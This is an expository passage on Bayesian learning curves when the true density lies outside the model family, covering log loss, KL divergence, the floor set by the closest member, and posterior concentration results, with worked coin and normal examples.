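# Bayesian Learning Curves When the True Density Lies Outside the Model Family

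## Bayesian updating, log loss and learning curves

Bayesian inference starts with a collection of candidate probability distributions, gives each one a weight, and revises the weights as observations come in. A learning curve shows how well a Bayesian learner predicts the next observation as a function of how many it has already seen. When one of the candidates generated the data, the predictions approach the truth at a rate that depends on the number of adjustable parameters, and the theory of this case is old and mostly settled. In practice, the candidates are usually all wrong to some degree. Under suitable conditions, the learner then settles on the least wrong candidate, and its predictions usually stop improving before they match the true distribution.

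### A family of coins

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. Each θ between 0 and 1 gives one distribution over heads and tails, and together these distributions form a parametric family, which is a set of densities p(x|θ) indexed by a list θ of d numbers. ("Density" here includes ordinary probabilities, as with the coin.) A coin has d = 1, and a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance has d = 2. The density q that generates the data is defined separately from the family. The learner does not know q and sees only independent draws from it. In the running example, q is a coin with head probability 0.6.

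Before any flips the learner spreads its belief over θ in a prior distribution. The data enter through the likelihood, which is the probability that a given θ assigns to the flips observed. For s heads in n flips, in a particular order, the likelihood is θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s). Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the data:

posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / marginal likelihood.

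The marginal likelihood is the integral of the numerator over all θ, which is the probability of the observed flips averaged over θ with the prior as weights. It is the normalising constant of the posterior, and the whole learning curve can be computed from it.

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) work through the standard coin-flipping case in *The Bayesian Way*. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the posterior after s heads in n flips is Beta(a + s, b + n − s). With a uniform prior, which is Beta(1, 1), 7 heads in 10 flips give the posterior Beta(8, 4), whose mean is 8/12, or about 0.667. This mean is a weighted average of the prior mean 0.5, with weight 2/12, and the observed frequency 0.7, with weight 10/12. More flips shift the weight towards the observed frequency.

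### Three predictions from one posterior

A posterior is a belief about θ, and there is more than one way to turn it into a forecast of the next flip.

The Bayes prediction averages the members' densities, weighted by the posterior. In the example, this gives heads a probability of 0.667. With a uniform prior, the general formula is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which goes back to Laplace. The plug-in prediction uses only the maximum-likelihood member, here θ = 0.7, and does not depend on the prior. The Gibbs prediction draws one θ at random from the posterior and forecasts with that member alone, so it might be 0.6 on one draw and 0.8 on another.

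An average of coin distributions is also a coin distribution, so in this example the Bayes prediction belongs to the family. This is not true of every family. Sosa and colleagues also treat normal data with unknown mean and known variance 1. If the prior on the mean is normal with variance 1, then after nine observations the posterior for the mean has variance 0.1, and the Bayes prediction is normal with variance 1.1. Every member of the family has variance 1, so this prediction lies outside it. The extra 0.1 comes from the learner's remaining uncertainty about the mean, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

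The plug-in prediction has the well-known defect that it can assign zero probability to a possible outcome. If the first three flips of a coin with head probability 0.6 all land heads, maximum likelihood sets θ = 1 and gives tails a probability of zero, although the true probability is 0.4. How much this matters depends on the scoring rule.

### Log loss, entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

The score throughout is log loss. If a prediction p assigned probability p(x) to the outcome x that occurred, the loss is −ln p(x), measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a coin flip, a forecast of 0.5 for heads has a loss of 0.693 nats whichever way the coin lands. A forecast of 0.99 for heads has a loss of 0.01 nats if the coin lands heads and 4.6 if it lands tails. If a forecast is certain and wrong, the loss is infinite.

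Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes with No Shame* that the plug-in prediction for coins, s/n after s heads in n tosses, has infinite expected log loss for every θ strictly between 0 and 1 and at every sample size. This is because a run of all heads or all tails always has some chance of occurring, and the plug-in prediction then gives the other outcome probability zero. The Bayes prediction (s + ½)/(n + 1), which comes from a Beta(½, ½) prior, has lower expected log loss at every such θ.

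Even someone who knew q would suffer some loss, since the flips are random. The expected log loss of q itself is its entropy. For the coin with head probability 0.6 it is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.673 nats. Any other prediction p costs more on average, and the surplus is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q:

D(q || p) = the expected value, under q, of ln [q(x) / p(x)].

So the expected log loss of p equals the entropy of q plus D(q || p). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and q coincide. Suppose the coin is the 0.6 coin and the forecast is 0.5. Then

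D(0.6 || 0.5) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 ≈ 0.020 nats.

This agrees with the difference between the two losses already computed, 0.693 − 0.673.

The divergence is not symmetric, because it averages over data from the first argument only. For two similar coins the difference is slight, with D(0.5 || 0.6) = 0.0204 and D(0.6 || 0.5) = 0.0201. It grows when one of the two coins is close to certain. Forecasting heads with probability 0.99 when the coin is fair adds an expected 1.61 nats of log loss per flip, because half the flips land tails, which the forecast gave probability 0.01. The expected excess is only 0.64 nats if the forecast is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.99. Below, q always comes first because it generates the data used to score the prediction.

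Log loss also differs among the three predictions from the posterior after 7 heads in 10. With q at 0.6, the expected loss on the next flip is 0.683 nats for the Bayes prediction, 0.696 for the plug-in prediction, and 0.731 for the Gibbs prediction, averaged over the random draw of θ. The order of the first two is partly due to chance, since with 6 heads in the sample the plug-in prediction would have been exactly right. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, defines the Bayes loss using the logarithm of the posterior average and the Gibbs loss using the posterior average of the logarithms. Because the logarithm is concave, the Bayes loss is never larger than the Gibbs loss from the same posterior, whatever the value of q.

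### The learning curve and the marginal likelihood

The learning curve is the expected log loss of the Bayes prediction for a new observation after n observations. The expectation is over both the sample and the new observation. Much of the later theory depends on a second description of the same curve.

If a Bayesian learner predicts observations one at a time, updating after each, its total log loss over n observations equals minus the log marginal likelihood of all n. Suppose it predicts coin flips with a uniform prior on θ, the probability of heads, and sees heads, heads, tails. It gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4 as they arrive, and the product is 1/12. The marginal likelihood of the sequence is the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1, which is also 1/12. The two are equal for any family and any prior by the chain rule of probability. Taking minus the logarithm of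 the product gives the total log loss, which is ln 12 here, or about 2.48 nats.

Write F(n) for minus the log marginal likelihood of the first n observations. The loss on observation n + 1 is F(n + 1) − F(n), and averaging over data gives

expected log loss after n observations = E[F(n + 1)] − E[F(n)].

The learning curve is thus the one-step increase of the expected total. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) states this identity for an arbitrary q, so the growth of F with n determines the learning curve even when the model family does not contain q.

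The identity requires the standard form of Bayes' rule. Some remedies for wrong model families raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) gives the corresponding sum for general η. The losses still add up to a single integral, but each loss is now −(1/η) times the log of the posterior average of p(x|θ)^η, which is the log loss of the Bayes prediction only when η = 1.

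Cumulative log loss and the loss on the next observation can rank two models differently. The log marginal likelihood corresponds to the area under the learning curve, and according to *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), the first few terms often decide which model scores higher. A learner with a badly placed prior incurs high loss on its early predictions. That loss stays in the total but may barely affect the height of the curve after ten thousand observations, so the current height is the better guide to how well a model will predict from now on.

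### The benchmark: a family that contains q

A family is well-specified if some member equals q, and misspecified otherwise. If it is well-specified and the usual smoothness conditions hold, the learning curve falls to the entropy of q, and for large n the excess above it is about d/(2n), where d is the number of free parameters. *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* (2015) cites this as a known result for the Bayes prediction. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) reports a matching limit on what any method can achieve for a variable with K possible outcomes, where d = K − 1. The smallest worst-case expected excess is (K − 1)/(2n), or 1/(2n) for a coin, up to terms that vanish faster than 1/n.

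The running totals agree with the one-step result. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define the learning curve as a one-step difference, as above, and find that with K parameters the part of the total that reflects learning grows as (K/2) log N after N observations. From n to n + 1, (d/2) ln n increases by about d/(2n).

*Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood* (2008) shows that the plug-in prediction has the same leading term, d/(2n), in problems regular enough for its expected loss to be finite. Polson and Zantedeschi's example shows that the coin is not one of these problems. But the samples that make the expected loss infinite become very rare as n grows, and in a typical large sample the plug-in excess is of the same 1/n size.

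For the uniform prior and the 0.6 coin one can compute the whole curve exactly by summing over the possible numbers of heads.

| Flips seen, n | Expected log loss (nats) | Excess over the entropy | 1/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.020 | – |
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.746 | 0.073 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.712 | 0.039 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.678 | 0.0049 | 0.005 |

By 100 flips the formula is accurate to within a few per cent, but at the start it is useless, and the curve rises. The uniform prior's first forecast of 0.5 happens to be close to 0.6, and a single flip moves the forecast to 1/3 or 2/3. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) gives the general rule that more data help a Bayesian when the curve is averaged over true parameters drawn from the learner's own prior. The curve for one fixed coin can therefore rise without contradicting the rule.

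### What a wrong family takes away

The benchmark is reassuring largely because it assumes that q is among the candidates. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states this assumption as a requirement of the Bayesian framework, and the guarantee it gives depends on the assumption. Suppose the candidates form a countable list and the true one has prior weight w. The learner's mixture then gives any sequence of data at least w times the probability that the truth gives it, so the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the truth by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. With w = 1/100 the total excess is at most about 4.6 nats, so the average excess per observation goes to zero. (In a continuous family no single member has positive weight, which is why the total excess there grows slowly, as (d/2) ln n.) If the truth is not on the list, w is zero and the bound is infinite.

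Watanabe's 2022 paper starts from the opposite position, in which the person who writes down a family and a prior knows that both are fictional and wants to know how they will perform against a q that may match neither. Suppose a learner's prior covers only coins with head probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. However many times it flips a coin with head probability 0.6, its forecast never falls below 0.7, so its loss stays above the entropy by at least a fixed amount, the floor. Bayes' rule still applies, and the learning curve is still the one-step increase of E[F(n)]. The open questions when no member of the family equals q are where the posterior goes, what loss the curve approaches, and whether the excess above that loss is still d/(2n).

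## The closest member of the family and the floor it sets

Even when every member of the family is wrong, one of them usually has a lower expected log loss than the rest. Take the learner whose prior covers only head probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9, flipping a coin with head probability 0.6. The best member available is θ = 0.7, and its divergence from q is

D(0.6 || 0.7) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0226 nats.

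At θ = 0.8 the divergence is 0.105, and at θ = 0.9 it is 0.311.

For any family, the closest member θ* is the parameter value at which D(q || p(x|θ)) is smallest. The floor is that smallest value:

floor = min over θ of D(q || p(x|θ)) = D(q || p(x|θ*)).

The closest member also has the lowest expected log loss in the family, because a member's expected log loss equals its divergence plus the entropy of q, which is the same for all θ. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, write that the difference in divergence between two members equals the difference in their expected log loss. One can therefore rank members by log loss without knowing the entropy of q.

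### Three parts of the loss

Splitting the divergence of any prediction p into the floor and a remainder gives

expected log loss = entropy of q + floor + excess loss,

where the excess loss is D(q || p) minus the floor. If the restricted learner currently forecasts heads with probability 0.75, the three parts are 0.6730, 0.0226 and 0.0315, for a total of 0.7271 nats. The entropy and the floor together make up the plateau L*, here 0.6956.

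The entropy depends only on q, and the floor depends on q and the family. The excess loss also depends on the sample, the prior and how the learner turns its posterior into a forecast. It cannot be negative for a prediction in the family, such as the plug-in prediction, but it can be negative for the Bayes prediction when that prediction lies outside the family.

Only the entropy is irreducible noise in the strict sense, since even someone who knew q would have an expected log loss equal to it. However, Kim (2026), in *Information-Geometric Decomposition of Generalization Error in Unsupervised Learning*, calls the floor the model error and describes it as irreducible because it would persist with infinitely many training samples. Kim also notes that a richer family lowers the floor. For continuous data, the entropy depends on the unit of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres adds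 ln 100, about 4.6 nats, to the entropy and to the plateau, but does not change the floor.

### From Huber to White

The idea entered statistics through maximum likelihood. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood of a fixed θ over n observations approaches the negative of its expected log loss, so the θ that maximises the average should approach θ*. In 1967 Peter Huber gave general conditions under which the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a definite limit even when no member of the family equals q. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Robert Berk with independently studying the same question from the Bayesian side, and notes that Berk mentioned the information-theoretic meaning of the limit only in passing.

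Hirotugu Akaike made that meaning central in 1973 by proposing to choose the estimate with the largest expected log-likelihood, which is the one with the smallest divergence from q. The proposal led to the Akaike information criterion (AIC). According to *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), existing theory justifies AIC as an estimate of the expected divergence of the plug-in prediction when the candidate family is a good approximation to q. A variant, the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC), covers misspecified families.

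White's 1982 paper combined these results for econometrics. The estimator, which White called quasi-maximum likelihood, converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may or may not be the right value for a particular parameter of interest, and the standard significance tests are no longer valid. In a review of White's later monograph, Shalizi describes this as a looser notion of consistency, which requires only convergence to the best approximation of the truth in relative entropy (KL divergence). Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) call the density p(x|θ*) the KL-projection. Geometrically, this is like dropping a perpendicular from q onto the family.

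### When there is no closest member, or more than one

A continuous divergence always has a minimum over a closed and bounded set of parameters, but it may not have one if the endpoints are excluded. If the restricted learner's family contains only the coins with θ strictly between 0.7 and 0.9, then 0.701 is a good choice, 0.7001 is a better one, and no choice is best. The floor is then the infimum, which the divergences approach but never reach, and it is still 0.0226.

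Two or more members can also tie for closest. Grünwald and van Ommen discuss a family of two coins, with head probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and data from a fair coin. Both members have divergence ln(1.25), about 0.223 nats, so they tie. Kleijn (2003), in *Bayesian Asymptotics Under Misspecification*, regards a tie as a more serious flaw in a model than misspecification alone, because estimates may then fail to settle on any single member. A milder tie occurs when several values of θ describe the same density. The closest density is then unique although θ* is not, and Grünwald and van Ommen pick any of the equivalent values.

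The divergence can also be infinite. If q gives positive probability to a region where a member has density zero, an observation will eventually fall there and the member's log loss will be infinite. The theorems in Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) assume that a closest member exists and has finite divergence, which implies that this member has positive density at almost every observation drawn from q.

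This requirement can determine θ* by itself. Consider the uniform densities on intervals from 0 to θ, and let q be a density that is positive on the whole interval from 0 to 2. A member with θ below 2 has infinite loss, and a member with θ of 2 or more has loss ln θ. The closest member is therefore θ = 2, even if only one observation in a thousand exceeds 1.

When the support of q extends beyond that of every member, no finite floor exists. Suppose a learner models weights with exponential densities, which allow only positive values, and the scale produces normal readings with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. About three readings in ten million are negative. This makes every member's divergence infinite, although a sample of ten thousand readings would almost certainly contain no negative ones. When a negative reading occurs, the likelihood is zero for all θ and Bayes' rule becomes 0/0.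 Kleijn and van der Vaart set this ratio to zero by convention, which keeps the formula defined but leaves the learner without a usable posterior.

The floor can be infinite even when the supports match. A normal density is positive everywhere, but its log loss grows with the square of the distance from the mean. If the data come from a Cauchy density, whose tails are so heavy that the expected squared distance is infinite, then every normal density has infinite expected loss. The floor is finite when the family is Cauchy and the data are normal.

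### Exponential families match moments

For many standard families θ* has a simple description. An exponential family consists of densities of the form

p(x|θ) = h(x) exp[θ · F(x) − ψ(θ)],

where F(x) is a list of functions of the data, the sufficient statistics, h(x) is a fixed factor, and ψ(θ) makes the density integrate to one. Coins, normal densities and exponential densities all fit this form. For a normal with known variance F(x) is x, and for a normal with unknown mean and variance it is the pair x and x².

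The expected log loss of a member is ψ(θ) − θ · E_q[F(x)], plus a term that does not involve θ. The derivative of ψ(θ) is the expected value of F(x) under the member itself, so the derivative of the loss is

E_θ[F(x)] − E_q[F(x)].

The gradient of the divergence from q is zero when the family member gives the sufficient statistics the same expected values as q does. Because the log-normalizer ψ is convex, this point is a minimum, and it is unique if no statistic is redundant. The closest normal density therefore has the same mean and variance as q, whatever the shape of q. The closest exponential density has the same mean as q. This is the population version of a fit in the Stanford notes, where the estimated rate is one over the sample mean. If q is a coin with heads probability 0.6 and the family contains only coins between 0.7 and 0.9, no member matches q's expectations, and the minimum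 is at the boundary, 0.7.

Moment matching also gives an exact formula for how much worse the other members are. The logarithm of p(x|θ*)/p(x|θ) is a linear function of F(x), and F(x) has the same expected value under q as under p(x|θ*). The expected value of that logarithm is therefore the same under both densities, which gives

D(q || p(x|θ)) = D(q || p(x|θ*)) + D(p(x|θ*) || p(x|θ)).

This is the Pythagorean identity, with divergences in place of squared lengths. The excess loss of any member is its divergence from the closest member, and q affects the excess loss only through θ*.

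Kim uses the identity to split the average divergence of fitted models into the floor and two nonnegative terms. One is the divergence from the closest member to a geometric average of the models fitted to different samples, and the other is the scatter of the fitted models around that average. The argument requires the family to be an exponential family or a subset of one defined by linear constraints on θ. Kim shows that the argument can fail for families with hidden variables, where the average of the fitted models may fit q better than the closest member does.

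In the two-coin family, for example, maximum likelihood picks 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability after an odd number of flips of a fair coin. The geometric average of these two coins is the fair coin, so its divergence from q is zero, below the floor of 0.223.

### Two worked floors

Let the family be the normal densities with variance 1 and unknown mean θ, and let q be normal with mean μ and variance 3. The expected log loss of a member is

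½ ln(2π) + ½ [3 + (μ − θ)²].

The minimum is at θ* = μ, where the loss is 0.919 + 1.5 = 2.419 nats. The entropy of q is ½ ln(2πe · 3), or 1.968, and subtracting it leaves

floor = (3 − 1 − ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.451 nats.

The learner will find the right mean but remain overconfident, because every member has variance 1. The floor is lower when the members are too wide instead of too narrow. If q has variance 1/3 instead, the variances still differ by a factor of three, but the floor is only (1/3 − 1 + ln 3)/2, about 0.216.

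The plateau of 2.419 nats does not determine the floor. A normal q with variance e², about 7.39, has exactly this entropy, so a learner whose family contains that q would level off at the same height with a floor of zero. Finding the floor requires separate information about the entropy of q.

For the second example let the variance be free and let q be a Laplace density, exp(−|x − m|/b)/(2b), which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal. Its variance is 2b² and its entropy is 1 + ln(2b). By moment matching, the closest normal has mean m and variance 2b², and its expected log loss is ½ ln(2πe · 2b²). The scale b cancels in the difference, and

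floor = (ln π − 1)/2 ≈ 0.072 nats.

When the mean and variance are right, the wrong shape sets a floor about a sixth as high as the wrong variance did in the first example. By the Pythagorean identity, the two contributions add. If q is a Laplace density with variance 3 and the family has variance 1, the floor is 0.072 for the shape plus 0.451 for the variance, or 0.523 nats.

Shape matters more for data with sharp edges. Kleijn considers normal densities with variance 1 and data from the uniform density q on the interval from 0 to 2. Here θ* is 1, the mean of q. The table compares this normal family with two others on the same data.

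| Family | Closest member | Probability it gives to [0, 2] | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | mean 1 | 0.683 | 0.392 |
| Exponential | rate 1 | 0.865 | 0.307 |
| Normal, variance free | mean 1, variance 1/3 | 0.917 | 0.176 |

The exponential density is closer to q than the symmetric normal with variance 1, even though the exponential falls by a factor of more than seven between 0 and 2, where q is flat. The normal puts nearly a third of its probability on values that never occur. This contributes −ln 0.683, or 0.382 nats, which is almost all of the normal's floor.

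### Floors of zero outside the family

The floor can be zero even when the family does not contain q. Suppose a coin always lands heads and the family contains every head probability θ strictly between 0 and 1. The divergence of a member is −ln θ, which is always positive but approaches zero as θ approaches 1, so no member is closest. With a uniform prior, the forecast probability of heads after n heads is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the loss still shrinks towards zero, the entropy of q.

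By the definition used here, the family is misspecified, but adding the single point θ = 1 would make it well-specified without changing any forecast. Under Kleijn's definition, which suits Bayesian practice better, a prior is misspecified if it gives zero probability to some neighbourhood of q. Whether a prior is misspecified then depends on how one measures distance from q. If distance is the difference in head probability, the uniform prior on coins is not misspecified.

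In a smoothly parametrised family with a fixed number of parameters, this situation arises only when θ approaches an edge or goes to infinity. Families of unlimited size can come arbitrarily close to q everywhere. In *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits*, Basak, Roy and Bhattacharya (2026) study a prior over mixtures of regression trees, which divide the inputs into finitely many regions and fit each region separately. They assume only that the true regression function is continuous, so their trees may be unable to reproduce it. The infimum of the divergence rate is still zero, and they prove that the posterior converges to the truth at a rate of about n^(−1/4). They call their model misspecified, which is correct in the sense that q may lie outside the family, but its learning curve has no positive floor.

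### The closest member under other losses

The floor measures excess log loss, which may not increase the error a user cares about. If the user only has to call heads or tails, the best call is heads under every coin from 0.7 to 0.9, as it is under the true 0.6 coin. That call is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the lowest error rate any forecaster can achieve.

In linear regression the connection is closer. The family gives a normal density for an outcome y around a linear function of the inputs, with coefficients β and variance σ². Grünwald and van Ommen show that the expected log loss of a member is

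S(β)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²),

where S(β) is the expected squared error of the linear prediction. For any fixed σ², the β with the lowest log loss is also the β with the lowest squared error, even if the true noise is not normal and the true relationship is not linear. When σ² is free, setting the derivative to zero gives σ² = S(β*). The closest member then states its own expected squared error correctly, a property that Grünwald and van Ommen call reliability.

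The closest member can have the lowest possible squared error and still have a positive floor. Suppose the true relationship is linear and the noise is normal, with variance 0.1 for half of the inputs and 1.9 for the other half. The closest member has the true coefficients and σ² = 1, the average of the two variances. No predictor can achieve a lower squared error, but the floor is −¼ ln(0.1 × 1.9), about 0.415 nats, because the model has the wrong noise variance at every input. Kleijn and van der Vaart rely on the same distinction between estimating the regression function and modelling the noise when they show that Bayesian regression with a normal error model can recover the regression function even if the real errors are not normal.

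Under absolute error the closest normal can be the wrong choice. Let q be the exponential density with mean 1 and the family be the normals with variance 1. The closest member has θ* = 1, and predicting 1 gives an expected absolute error of 0.736. The median of q is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and predicting it lowers the expected error to the same value, although the normal centred there has an expected log loss 0.047 nats higher. For such tasks Grünwald and van Ommen suggest either designing a new model or building the loss into the densities, by making each density proportional to exp(−γ × loss) for some positive γ. With absolute error this produces a family of Laplace densities, whose closest member is centred at the median of q.

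## Why the posterior settles on the closest member, and what that requires

Suppose a learner allows only two head probabilities, 0.5 and 0.8, gives them equal prior weight, and tosses a coin whose true head probability is 0.6. Each head multiplies the posterior odds of 0.5 against 0.8 by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. In logarithms, a head subtracts 0.470 and a tail adds 0.916. Heads come up more often but tails count for more, so the expected change per toss is positive:

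0.4 × 0.916 − 0.6 × 0.470 ≈ 0.0845 nats.

This is the gap between the two divergences, D(0.6 || 0.8) = 0.1047 and D(0.6 || 0.5) = 0.0201. For any two candidates p₁ and p₂, the expected log posterior odds of p₁ against p₂ after n observations are

log prior odds + n × [D(q || p₂) − D(q || p₁)].

After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the log odds are 8.45, so the learner favours 0.5 by about 4,700 to 1. With a prior of a million to one in favour of 0.8, the learner would need about 164 tosses, on average, to reach even odds.

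Chance matters at this sample size. With 65 heads in 100 the odds favour 0.5 by only 4.6 to 1, and with 67 or more, which happens in about 9 per cent of samples, they favour 0.8. But the expected log odds grow in proportion to n, while their standard deviation grows only as √n. After 1,000 tosses the expected value is 84.5 and the standard deviation 21.5, and fewer than one sample in 10,000 favours 0.8. By the same reasoning, if one candidate in any finite list is strictly closest and has positive prior weight, its posterior probability tends to one.

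### From a list to a continuum

In a continuous family, each individual θ usually has zero prior probability, so we ask whether the posterior concentrates in every small neighbourhood of θ*. Infinitely many other members fit worse than θ* in the long run, but on any given sample some of them fit better than their long-run average, and their combined posterior weight might not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

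Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the members with the smallest divergence from q. In 1998 Olaf Bunke and Xavier Milhaud gave conditions under which Bayes estimates in parametric families converge to θ* when it is unique. Later work extended the concentration result to families with infinitely many parameters and added convergence rates.

The proofs all start from the same fraction. Write p* for the closest density, p(x|θ*), and let R(θ) be the product, over the n observations, of p(x|θ)/p*(x). The posterior probability of a set A of parameter values is then

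posterior(A) = ∫ over A of R(θ) × prior(θ) dθ / ∫ over all θ of R(θ) × prior(θ) dθ.

The posterior probability of a set A is a ratio of integrated likelihoods, and dividing the numerator and denominator by the likelihood of p* leaves it unchanged. If A stays away from θ*, we have to show that the numerator shrinks faster than the denominator. The denominator is easier to handle than the numerator. As long as the prior puts some mass on members whose divergence is close to the minimum, the denominator shrinks more slowly than e^(−nβ) for every β > 0.

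### Powers of the likelihood ratio

The expected value of R can be large even when R is small in a typical sample, so a proof can't rely on that expected value being small. This happens even with two coins. Under the 0.6 coin, the ratio of the 0.8 coin's probability to the 0.5 coin's probability has expected value 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12. After 100 tosses, R for the 0.8 coin is about 1/4,700 in a typical sample, but its expected value is 1.12 to the power 100, or about 84,000, because a few samples with many heads dominate the average.

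Raising the ratio R to a power α between 0 and 1 reduces the influence of samples where R is very large. If the expected value of (p/p*)^α is below 1, the expected value of R^α falls exponentially with n. By Markov's inequality, R is then small in nearly all samples, because a nonnegative quantity with a small mean is rarely large.

When the family contains q, p* = q and α = ½ always works. The expected value of √(p/q) is then 1 − H²/2, where H is the Hellinger distance between p and q, and H² is the integral of (√p − √q)². This expected value is below 1 for every p other than q, which is why Hellinger distance is the standard measure of distance in the well-specified theory. In a misspecified family α = ½ can fail, as it does in the two-coin example.

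| Power α | Expected value of (p/p*)^α, with p = 0.8, p* = 0.5, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.994 |
| 0.2 | 0.992 |
| 0.3 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1.012 |
| 1 | 1.12 |

The expected value at α = ½ is above 1, so the bound on R grows with n and proves nothing. At α = 0.2 it is below 1 and the bound shrinks. A small enough power works for any member worse than p*, because for small α the expected value is approximately

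1 − α × [D(q || p) − floor].

The same problem arises with the normal densities of variance 1. If the data are normal with variance v and the same mean as p*, a member whose mean differs from it by t gives an expected power of exp[t²(α²v − α)/2], which is below 1 only when α < 1/v. In the example with a floor of 0.451 nats, v = 3, so α must be less than one third. Kleijn and van der Vaart plot this kind of curve for data with variance 2 and observe that proofs may need small powers even for standard parametric families.

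### The theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart

Kleijn and van der Vaart's main theorem, published in 2006, gives the rate at which the posterior concentrates around p*, as well as the limit. Let d be a distance between densities, and let ε_n be a radius that shrinks to zero slowly enough that nε_n² still goes to infinity. Under the theorem's conditions, the posterior probability of all members farther than Mε_n from p* in the distance d goes to zero, for a large enough constant M. The theorem requires a finite floor and a finite expected value of p/p* under q for every member p. Its two main conditions concern the prior and the size of the family.

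The prior-mass condition requires the members that predict almost as well as p* to have total prior probability at least exp(−Lnε_n²), for some constant L. These are the members for which ln(p*/p) and its square both have expected value at most ε_n². In the proof, this condition keeps the denominator from becoming too small. The bound on the square makes the sample average of ln(p*/p) unlikely to stray far from its expected value, so the denominator is unlikely to fall much below exp(−nε_n²) times the prior probability of these members.

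The entropy condition limits the number of ways in which a bad member could fit the sample by luck. ("Entropy" here means the logarithm of a number of covering sets, not the entropy of q.) Take the members whose distance from p* lies between ε and 2ε, for any ε above ε_n. It must be possible to cover them with at most exp(nε_n²) convex sets, and every density p in each set must have, for some α between 0 and 1,

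expected value of (p/p*)^α ≤ exp(−ε²/4).

For each covering set, the proof constructs a statistical test, a rule for deciding from the data whether to reject q in favour of that set. Each test wrongly rejects q with probability at most exp(−nε²/4). With exp(nε_n²) sets at distance ε = Mε_n, the total chance of error is about exp(nε_n² − nM²ε_n²/4), which goes to zero if M is greater than 2. On samples where no test rejects q, members of the covering sets contribute very little to the numerator.

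The sets have to be convex because the numerator averages the likelihood over a whole set, and an average of bad members can predict well. Suppose the candidates are coins with head probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and q is again 0.6. Both 0.4 and 0.8 are worse than 0.5, but their equal mixture has head probability 0.6 and matches q exactly. A covering set that held both would fail the condition, so the proof has to treat them separately. In this example the posterior still settles on 0.5. In larger families, mixtures that predict better than p* can prevent concentration, as in a regression experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen.

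The ratio p/p* must have finite expected value because of the tests used in the proof. The proof turns the contribution of a member p into a probability calculated under the function p × q/p*, which need not integrate to one. The integral of this function is the expected value of p/p* under q. Kleijn and van der Vaart therefore extend the theory of testing to such functions, and their extension requires the integral to be finite.

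The requirement can fail for ordinary data. Let the family again be the normals with variance 1, and let q be a Laplace density centred at zero with scale 1. For a member with mean t, p/p* is exp(tx − t²/2), and its expected value is infinite when t is 1 or more. The posterior still concentrates. With a normal prior of variance 1 centred at zero, the posterior is normal with variance 1/(n + 1), and its mean is n/(n + 1) times the sample average, which converges to zero by the law of large numbers. So the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In regression, the requirement becomes a condition on the errors. When the model assumes normal errors, Kleijn and van der Vaart require the true errors to have very light tails, with a finite expected value of exp(M|error|) for every M. When the model assumes Laplace errors, they need no tail condition, only some smoothness in the distribution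 of the true errors.

For a smooth family with finitely many parameters, a refined version of the theorem gives a radius of order 1/√n, provided θ* is not on the edge of the parameter set and the prior density is bounded away from zero and infinity. The posterior's shape within that radius is usually close to normal. If θ* is on the edge, the posterior can be much narrower. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that when normals with variance 1 and mean at least 1 are fitted to data with mean 0, the posterior concentrates on θ* = 1 at the rate 1/n.

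The learner restricted to head probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9 is in the same position. At θ = 0.7 the divergence from the 0.6 coin rises with a slope of 0.476. With a uniform prior and 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior distribution of θ − 0.7 is approximately exponential, with mean 1/(0.476 × 1,000), or 0.0021, and about 95 per cent of the posterior lies below θ = 0.7063. A learner with a uniform prior on all coins would have a posterior standard deviation of 0.0155 around 0.6, so the restricted learner is more certain even though its estimate is wrong.

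### A shorter proof

Much of the difficulty in that theorem comes from the tests. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, avoid them and reach the limit, though not the rate, by a more direct route. They compare three ways of stating that a set A of densities stays away from p*:

- The divergence from q exceeds the floor by at least some fixed ε > 0 for every p in A.
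- For every p in A there is a power α, which may depend on p, that brings the expected value of (p/p*)^α below e^(−δ), for one fixed δ > 0.
- One power α does this for every p in A.

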